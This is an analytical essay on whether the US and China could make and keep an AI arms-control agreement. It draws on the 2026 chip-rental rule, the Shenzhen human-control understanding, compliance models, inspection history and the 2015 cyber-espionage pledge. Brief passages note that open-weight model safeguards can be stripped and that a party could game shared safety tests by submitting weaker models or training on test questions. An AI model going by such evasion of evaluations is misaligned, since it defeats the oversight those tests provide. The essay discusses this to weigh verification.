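# US–China distrust over technology agreements and the prospects for AI arms control

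## What an AI agreement could ask of each side

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats the other's progress as a possible security threat. In 2026 they began to discuss limits on AI, while each accused the other of breaking earlier promises about technology. Whether they could make and keep an AI agreement depends partly on that history and partly on what the agreement would require of them.

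One week in November 2026 held both the rivalry and the attempt to contain it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a rule against Chinese companies' renting advanced American chips in third countries; BIS (2026) presented it on 15 November as a way to stop them from getting round existing restrictions. Four days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That, at least, is the account that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on television, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relayed it. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands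 for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI since September 2026.)

Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit a military or dangerous technology, or to be open about it. Two states can sign an arms-control agreement and keep every weapon they own. Compliance means honoring a commitment's purpose as well as its wording, since a party can often follow the wording and still defeat the purpose. Verification is the set of methods one party uses to check whether another complies.

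### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

Long-range missiles suit this sort of bargain fairly well because they are large, governments control them, they have little civilian use, and a satellite or an inspector can count their launchers. An AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers, called weights, that is easy to copy. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an "open-weight" model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on their own cloud servers without going through Z.ai. Anyone with enough chips could have done the same. Whoever hosts an open-weight model can also strip out its safeguards, and no later treaty could recall the copies.

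The same model also serves civil and military ends. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on solving mathematics problems, porting software between programming languages, and turning flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. A government that banned the model to prevent such attacks would also give up its use for mathematics and porting software. BIS faces the same tension in its announcement, which commits it both to spreading American computing technology for legitimate commerce and to keeping that technology from uses that threaten national security.

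An agreement between governments would also depend on the companies that build the models, which answer to investors and race against competitors at home. Z.ai, for example, has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, and CAISI put its market value at about $65 billion that July. A government that promised restraint would have to impose it on firms like Z.ai. If a firm broke the rules, the other side would find it hard to tell whether the firm had disobeyed its government or the government had been deceptive.

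Hardware is the part of AI most like a missile, because it is a physical object. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers have reached the frontier largely by spending more on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and, much less confidently, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025. Training on that scale needs very large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so an outsider has some hope of noticing it.

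However, training compute only loosely predicts what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model of January 2025 with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, yet R1 scores 139 on Epoch's capabilities index and GPT-4 scores 126. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's compute would have blocked GPT-4 but allowed R1, the more capable model. The two countries would have to lower any FLOP limit regularly and renegotiate each time.

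Export controls ban, or require a licence for, the sale of listed goods, such as advanced AI chips, to certain countries. American rules already restrict the export of certain advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). VOA notes, however, that Washington has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processor. These controls limit a dangerous technology, but they are not arms control, because one government imposes them and the other has promised nothing. A Chinese firm that gets hold of forbidden chips may break American law, but that should not be counted as a promise broken by the Chinese government.

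### How close the two countries are

Most measurements made in 2026 put China's best models roughly half a year behind America's. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. An earlier CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI calculates an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber skills alone, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

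Some analysts see almost no gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent after DeepSeek's September release, based on a score of 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's model on the public test LiveBench, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure is compatible with a lag of months, because when every leading model scores highly on a test, the scores bunch together whatever the models' real differences. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 came within about four points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a well-known set of science questions (91.4 against 95.5), but fell 36 points short on a software test that CAISI had kept private (41.7 against 78.0). The lag in months is the better guide here, but it compares only models that outsiders can test, and neither country's laboratories have to show what they hold back.

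The gap may also be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested in late November that it could reach nine months as Chinese firms lose access to rented chips, but that is a guess, and nobody has yet measured the effect of the new restrictions.

### Four kinds of agreement

Four kinds of AI agreement cover most of the range of what the two governments could be asked to do. From least to most demanding, they are channels for warning and talk, declared rules of conduct, shared testing and safety standards, and limits on training or deployment. How much one side would gain by cheating, and how much the honest side would lose, differs sharply among the four.

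A channel for warning and talk can be a hotline, a named office on each side, or a regular meeting of officials. One example is the incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up. A government could abuse it by staying silent after an accident or by sending a false account to buy time, but it would gain little from the channel because it could do either without one. An honest government gives away some information, because warning a rival that an AI system has got out of control also reveals that the system exists. It would lose more if its officials took the other side's silence as proof that nothing had happened and stopped watching for accidents, which would leave them worse off than if they had no channel and kept watching.

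Under declared rules of conduct, each government states what its own forces will or will not do with AI. The usual example is a promise that a human being will always decide on a nuclear launch; the Shenzhen understanding is broader. How much a government gains by cheating depends on which decision the rule covers. In conventional combat, cheating could make its forces faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. If one side waited for human approval and the other did not, the first could lose engagements it would otherwise have won. For nuclear launches, leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the decision in human hands, whatever a rival does, so an honest government gives up little by making the promise. It would give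 up more if it feared a first strike on its leadership so much that it wanted retaliation to be automatic.

Declared rules are also weak because nobody outside a command post can see how a decision was made. Liao worries that without a clear list of the decisions humans must make, commanders under the pressure of war will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation within a second follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work in practice.

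Shared testing and safety standards would require the parties to agree on which abilities are dangerous, how to measure them, and what safeguards a developer must have in place. Allies already do some of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In an agreement between rivals, one side could cheat by submitting a less capable version of a model and keeping the more capable one for itself. It could also train its models on the test questions, or study the tests to learn which attacks the other side fears most. CAISI, the American institute, keeps several of its tests private, and sharing them with a rival would risk spoiling them.

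Honest compliance would also burden the two sides unevenly. American testers can examine Chinese open-weight models without permission, whereas Chinese testers would need American companies' consent to look as deeply into models whose weights are secret. But a common standard would probably require more change from Chinese developers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten exercises in building software attacks and answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did. Beijing is unlikely to accept CAISI's findings as neutral, because CAISI is part of the US government. Even a standard that both sides accepted would do little for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. To limit that risk, the parties would have to restrict the release of the models themselves.

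The most demanding kind of agreement would limit training or deployment. The parties might cap the compute used for any one model, pause training above some level of capability, or forbid certain releases and uses. A forbidden open-weight release would be easy to detect because it would be public. Secret training, or the use of a model inside an army or an intelligence service, would be far harder to detect, and a side that cheated in these ways could gain the lead in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* to question how much lead would ever be enough. Based on Epoch AI's average, if American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies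 continued at their old pace, China would catch up after seven months and lead for the remaining five.

That sum depends mostly on the assumption about pace. Qian thinks a shortage of advanced chips holds Chinese developers back and that an American slowdown would not relieve it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 to one. Chinese firms may also owe part of their speed to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, though several of them deny it. If American models stopped improving, those firms would have nothing new to copy from them. Seven months therefore looks like the short end of the range, at least while the chip restrictions hold.

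Chinese officials would also have reason to be alarmed by the same numbers. If the United States secretly broke a cap, it could exploit the breach with 16 times China's computing power, and even a cap that both sides kept could leave China fixed in second place. China might well ask for relief from export controls as a condition of signing. Washington would then be giving up its present means of slowing China in exchange for a promise to observe the cap.

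The consequences of misplaced trust therefore range from an unanswered phone call to the loss of the technological lead, so one kind of agreement might hold where another fails. The question is which of the four kinds can survive distrust, and under what conditions. Past conduct helps answer this, because a government deciding whether to sign has to estimate how likely the other is to cheat and how long the cheating would go unnoticed.

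## When distrustful states can still agree

States sometimes sign agreements with rivals they think could cheat. A government can use simple algebra to work out the conditions under which this is sensible, then test them against evidence. Any numbers in these conditions are illustrative, because nobody has measured what an AI agreement would be worth to either country.

### How much trust a signature requires

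Suppose a government gains B from an agreement if the other side complies and loses L if it cheats, compared with having no agreement at all. Let q be the probability that the other side complies, as the government sees it. Signing is then worth qB − (1 − q)L on average, which is at least zero when

q ≥ L/(B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 0.8, so the government should sign only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will comply. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing being that sure of the other. For a hotline, where L might be a tenth of B, the threshold would be only about 0.09.

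Checks lower the threshold without making anyone more trustworthy. If they catch 90 per cent of cheating before it does harm, the expected loss from a cheating partner falls from 4 to 0.4 and the threshold falls to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. A government could then reasonably sign while believing that its rival would probably cheat. (This leaves out the cost of the checks, and assumes that cheating does no damage at all if they catch it in time.)

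A rival's record of keeping or breaking promises changes q, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The new odds of compliance equal the old odds, q/(1 − q), times the probability that a government that will comply this time would have produced that record, divided by the probability that one that will cheat would have produced it. Suppose q starts at 0.5, so the odds are 1, and the probability of having broken the earlier promise is 0.2 for a government that will comply and 0.6 for one that will cheat. Learning of a breach then cuts the odds to a third and q to 0.25, which is too low even for the agreement with checks. Learning that the rival kept the promise doubles the odds and raises q to about 0.67, which is enough for the agreement with checks but not for the one without them.

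How much a past breach should lower q depends only on how much more likely future violators were than future compliers to break the old promise. If future compliers would have broken it with probability 0.5 rather than 0.2, the same breach leaves q at about 0.45, and the agreement with checks is still worth signing. An old record is weak evidence when the old promise offered different rewards for cheating, was much harder to police, or depended on different leaders and agencies. Vague wording also weakens the evidence, because an honest government might have read the promise differently. A state also shows very little by keeping a promise to give up something it never wanted. Simply counting breaches can mislead, since a hundred violations that follow from one decision are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

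### What makes compliance pay

q depends on the agreement's terms as well as the other government's character. Suppose an agreement is worth b a year to a government that keeps it, and a year of cheating adds a further g. The other side detects the cheating with probability p, and detection ends the agreement for good. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a benefit of 1 next year is worth today.

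The agreement's future is worth bδ + bδ² + bδ³ and so on, which adds up to bδ/(1 − δ). By cheating this year, the government gains g and loses that future with probability p. Compliance therefore pays when g ≤ pbδ/(1 − δ), or

g/b ≤ pδ/(1 − δ).

The condition comes out the same for a government that plans to cheat every year until someone notices.

War would end most agreements between the countries fighting it. If h is the yearly chance of such a war, and governments would discount the next year by 5 per cent even without that risk, then δ = 0.95(1 − h). The table gives the largest temptation, g/b, at which a government still does better by complying.

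| Yearly chance of war (h) | Discount factor (δ) | Largest g/b if p = 0.3 | Largest g/b if detection is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.931 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| 5% | 0.903 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.95 | 3.2 |

At a 2 per cent risk of war, the agreement holds even if cheating would bring in four years' worth of the agreement's benefits. At 20 per cent, it fails if cheating would bring in one year's worth. Certain detection at the higher risk deters cheating less than a 30 per cent chance of detection at the lower risk, so better inspection cannot fully make up for an expectation of war. American assessments of when war over Taiwan might come therefore matter to an AI agreement even if it never mentions Taiwan. However, the estimate that matters is the potential cheat's own. A government that was planning a war would know the risk was high, and the other side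 might not.

The formula rests on the doubtful assumption that the risk of war is independent of the agreement. If secret AI progress would help a country win the war, g rises along with h and the real decline is steeper than the table shows. But an agreement that made war less likely would be worth more to both sides. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides had kept.

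Its most contested assumption is that the deal ends once a breach is detected. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If Washington acted on only half the breaches it found, a p of 0.3 would in effect be 0.15, and the tolerable temptation at 2 per cent war risk would fall from 4.0 to 2.0. Better sensors would not make Washington more willing to act on the breaches it finds.

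### When one breach is enough

The formula assumes that cheating brings a gain each year and that losing the agreement is a punishment. It fails if a single undetected breach can give one side an advantage the other cannot undo. A government with that advantage no longer needs the agreement, so it has little reason to fear detection a year later. To deter such a breach, the other side has to detect it and respond within the breakout time, which is how long a party needs to gain that advantage once it starts cheating.

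Checks that work over years may be useless over months. A steady 30 per cent yearly chance of detection catches about half of all breaches within two years but only 16 per cent within six months. Checks must also be better when a successful breach would bring larger gains. With a 2 per cent war risk, keeping the agreement forever is worth about 14.5 years of benefits. If a successful breakout were worth 100 years of benefits and a failed one nothing, the other side would have to stop about 86 per cent of attempts in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more hopeful about fast checks. It argues that agreements based on verification alone become dangerous if states believe a sudden move could be decisive, but that with near-real-time checks, such a move might have to succeed within hours.

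Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. It uses an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the six-month lag because the follower relies partly on copying the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so in the model a follower that starts cheating after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. An inspection system that took ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

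In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating, even though 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed. The required chance is low because he assumes that cheating gains a country little. Mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout 3.2, and a renewed race 1.0. If the breakout were worth 10, the required chance would be 83 per cent. At the monitoring cost he assumes, the pause can last 18.9 months before deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan does not offer these figures as forecasts, and says no evidence guides some of the values behind them. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start and overtakes the paused leader still loses the longer race once the leader restarts on schedule, so its breakout is decisive only if it can use a temporary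 lead. The shrinking response time is a more solid result, and it suggests that a long pause would need either inspections that tighten over time or a limit on new chips.

How tempted each government is to race for AI depends on how dangerous it thinks racing would be. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In this model, a country's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability down, so both countries cut it to the minimum. But this result follows from the model's assumptions, because the payoff doesn't include a disaster that would hurt both countries.

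*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the risk of catastrophe. A country that races runs a 15 per cent risk, and a country that pauses avoids adding to the danger. If both governments fear losing control of AI enough, both pause out of self-interest. At lower levels of fear, they may still race, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake. In some cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and the acceptance threshold becomes the main obstacle. Roussel and colleagues admit that the scope for a moratorium looks limited at present. They argue that fear is growing, but the open letters and opinion polls they cite are poor evidence of what US and Chinese leaders think.

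More fear does not always help, because it can make the threat of retaliation less credible. In Gan's model, a government that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme only if it recovers more strategic value than it adds in cost and danger. Restarting is worthwhile in his example, which sets the value of controlling AI at 4 and the value of survival apart from that control at 1. Putting other values into his formulas shows that restarting stops being worthwhile if both governments value survival at more than 3, but cheating remains attractive until that value passes 8. Between 3 and 8, each government still has reason to cheat but is too afraid to retaliate if the other does.

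### What inspection gives away

States seldom ease fears of cheating by opening themselves to inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets.

They model one state that might arm and another that watches it and might respond with its own build-up or with war. If the watching state's spies and satellites are good enough relative to the temptation to cheat, the two can make a deal without inspections. This is close to the compliance condition above, which requires that the arming state would lose more if caught than it expects to gain. Otherwise, the arming state has to let inspectors in and show them enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm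 its host than keep the deal. No deal is possible when the least openness that satisfies the inspector exceeds the most that is safe for the host.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the two sides could make monitoring so good that cheating under the agreement would bring no more than arming without it. This result depends on near-instant detection, so it is of little help where breakout is quick and checks are slow. The basic model lets only one state arm, but an online appendix shows that the main results hold when both can.

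Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam, so a thorough inspection would have exposed his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but it was weak evidence because he had reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had any.

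Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. The powers reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, which states could quickly expand with conscripts and civilian aircraft. France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

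The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the trade-off in 1987 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later asked for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Neither side had to trust the other more, because the new inspections revealed less.

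Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Other scholars start with motives. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one has to ask when adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance that might have led to war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states may seek disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side, and often more than one of these. These accounts are compatible with the trade-off if some agreements require workable inspection but inspection gives states no reason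 to want an agreement. An AI agreement would need both workable inspection and a motive to negotiate.

Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspector, better remote sensing, or more open societies might ease the trade-off. Neutral inspection failed in Iraq once American intelligence had infiltrated the inspection teams. China's closed political system makes the trade-off harder to ease, because outsiders learn less without inspections and inspectors would find more that Beijing wants to hide.

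### When civil and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. Since nearly all technology has both civil and military uses, they compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

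| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various checks | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970: talks but no agreement |

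Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and space technology moved into it over time. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance, because early military and scientific satellites were easy to tell apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Moscow wanted the American space shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Washington insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have settled the matter, but American officials feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about other military systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

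Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still accepted international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Nuclear sites are separate from most other military and economic activity, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no broader security concerns.

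Missile limits failed in 1964 but succeeded in the 1970s, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead think the missiles themselves had become easier to identify, because the Soviet Union had begun to put them in hardened silos while its space rockets stayed on open pads. AI limits could succeed through better monitoring, as in the first explanation, but success of the second kind would require military and civilian AI to become more distinct. There is little sign of that, since a single model such as GLM-5.2 can both do mathematics and attack a browser.

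Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. Any sign of military purpose would lie deep in a system's code, and states would refuse to show rivals algorithms that they also use in many other products and weapons. The evidence for their theory is fairly strong. They traced 24 technologies through 29 episodes and found strong support in 23, although they classified the episodes themselves. But only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of those produced a treaty against biological weapons, though without verification. They also left out components and technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors. AI fits awkwardly into a study of weapons and weapon platforms, so their forecast extends the theory well beyond the cases they tested.

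The forecast is most convincing for limits on military AI models. A cap on training compute would instead apply to data centres. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors can check a ban on making nuclear material at a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning it into bombs might require searches of many military bases. Checking large training runs looks more like inspecting the plants. But a data centre may serve many customers, so inspectors could learn far more than the size of a training run unless someone designs a check as narrow as the INF sensor.

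For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting what states do rather than what they possess. They accept that the other side could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, so this approach is unsuitable where one violation would bring decisive victory. It also works only when the forbidden conduct has visible effects. If a state broke a ban on using AI to attack power grids, the victim would have evidence of an attack, though perhaps not of who launched it or whether AI was involved. The Shenzhen understanding on human control does not meet this condition, because outsiders cannot see whether a human or an AI made the decision.

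## The 2015 cyber-espionage pledge and the hacking since

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Their pledge is the closest precedent for a US–China rule of conduct on AI, because it bound the same two governments and limited what they did with software rather than what software they possessed, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies that inspectors cannot easily check. By mid-2016 Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer American networks than in 2013, but by the end of 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the pledge. It is less clear how much the pledge contributed to the earlier decline, or whether China ever meant to keep it.

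### The pressure on China

Commercial cyber espionage is state-backed hacking to steal trade secrets for companies, as distinct from spying for national security. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the PLA's Unit 61398 with hacking five companies and a trade union. These were the first criminal charges the United States had filed against known state actors for hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. One officer allegedly stole pipework designs from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned enterprise. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute. The unit also allegedly assigned an officer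 to do programming for a state-owned company, including a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, which would tie a military hacker directly to a company that stood to profit.

A much larger theft fell outside the American complaint. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records, revealed a breach affecting about 4.2 million current and former employees. It then reported a second breach, of background investigations covering 21.5 million people, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) recounts. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" but did not directly blame its government, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*. The administration took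 care to separate political and military spying, which it considered legitimate, from the theft of industrial secrets. Clapper came close to congratulating the hackers, as Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, recalls. (Adam Segal directs the cyber-policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.)

In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on foreigners who profited from hacking, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that he might use it against Chinese companies. On 16 September he called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*). Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first Washington summit. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing tried to prevent this by sending Meng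 Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

### What Obama and Xi promised

The agreed text appears in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Both governments pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, intended to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year.

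The pledge was loosely worded. It did not mention spying for national security, so both governments could continue it. Whether a theft broke the pledge could depend on what the thief meant to do with the data, and a stolen navigation system could help a missile designer, a commercial manufacturer or both. The word "knowingly" excused a government that did not know what its contractors were stealing, or could plausibly claim not to. Segal and Laskai point out that attacks on defence contractors, or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, might not count as breaches.

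Xi stated the pledge more broadly. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The American Presidency Project, 2015), he rules out online theft of intellectual property without mentioning commercial advantage. Taken literally, that would have covered the designs of American fighter aircraft, though the difference probably means little, because he was speaking through an interpreter and the written text does mention commercial advantage. According to Obama, Xi also said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama told reporters that he accepted this.

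The agreement had no verification provisions. The ministers were to review how promptly each side answered requests for information, but neither government had to report on its own hackers or let anyone examine them. Obama said only that the United States would watch whether actions followed words.

Washington could accept such thin terms because it risked little. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, told Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, that the United States "didn't give up anything" to obtain the promise and kept its option to impose sanctions. In the formula for how much trust a signature requires, L was therefore close to zero, so the United States could reasonably sign even if it expected China to cheat. Obama also maintained that his government did not hack for commercial gain. If so,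 the pledge required no change in US behavior, and US compliance is little evidence of how Washington would treat a promise that required a sacrifice.

### Why the hacking fell

The main public evidence on Chinese compliance is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed the activity of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It found 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations and 80 elsewhere. The victims included public bodies as well as companies, so the 182 cases are not a count of commercial thefts.

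Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that the number of compromises fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. These monthly figures appear to count intrusions in progress rather than new ones, since 262 break-ins over 40 months comes to fewer than seven a month. A hacker who stayed inside a network for a year would then be counted about 12 times. The figures for the last few months are probably too low, because victims often discover a break-in long after it starts, and FireEye could not count undiscovered ones. This might exaggerate the end of the decline, but it could hardly account for a two-year fall.

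The fall in breaches began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also saw a drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity, but breaches were already falling by then. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China seemed to be keeping its promise and that breaches had fallen by 90 per cent in two years, but about 15 of those 24 months came before the pledge.

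The indictment of May 2014 fits the timing of the decline better than the other American measures do. According to Segal, unnamed officials told the Washington Post that much of the hacking had moved from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, because of the indictment. Such a move would reduce the hacking that outsiders could see more than it reduced the theft. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, although it may explain the dip before the summit and probably explains why China made the pledge when it did.

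Xi also had his own reasons to curb the hacking. He began an anti-corruption campaign in early 2013, took charge of a new internet-security body in February 2014, and put the army's cyber units under a single force at the end of 2015. FireEye expected these changes to increase central control and stop people from using the state's hackers for unauthorised or criminal ends. The changes could have reduced the hacking without any concession to Washington, but they better explain why Xi would want more control over espionage than why he would want China to steal less technology.

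The hackers may also have become harder to detect or moved to other targets. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused, and still able to get into corporate networks. Segal cites Dave Aitel, a former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA), who argued that hackers able to get into any network do not need to break into all of them. He also cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

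*Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017) provides the most specific evidence that the pledge itself mattered. Christopher Porter, then FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, describes an internal study of attacks on Western companies doing genetic research. Chinese groups had targeted these companies before the pledge and did so far less afterwards. Genetic testing remained a priority in China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, so demand for the secrets had evidently not disappeared. However, Porter gives no figures, and the general decline in attacks since 2014 would have reduced attacks in this field too.

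Rob Joyce of the NSA gave better evidence that the fall was real. Firstpost's *US accuses China of violating an anti cyber espionage bilateral agreement* reports that in November 2018 he said China was violating the agreement, but also that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made. Joyce had no reason to understate China's hacking, and the NSA does not depend on FireEye's customers for its information. Concealment therefore probably accounts for only part of the fall.

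The most likely explanation is that Xi was already bringing the PLA's conspicuous and loosely supervised hacking under control, and that American pressure led him to go somewhat further and make it a promise. If so, the first year or two of compliance should raise confidence in China only slightly, because Xi already partly wanted to do what he pledged.

### What a security company can and cannot prove

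FireEye could monitor the pledge without entering China because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's network, and the victim can hire anyone to look for them. The suspected cheat does not have to open its military systems to an inspector, which avoids much of the transparency–security trade-off. Porter argues that private monitoring could make other cyber agreements workable. He thinks companies may have kept a few ambiguous incidents from dominating American politics by documenting the broad decline.

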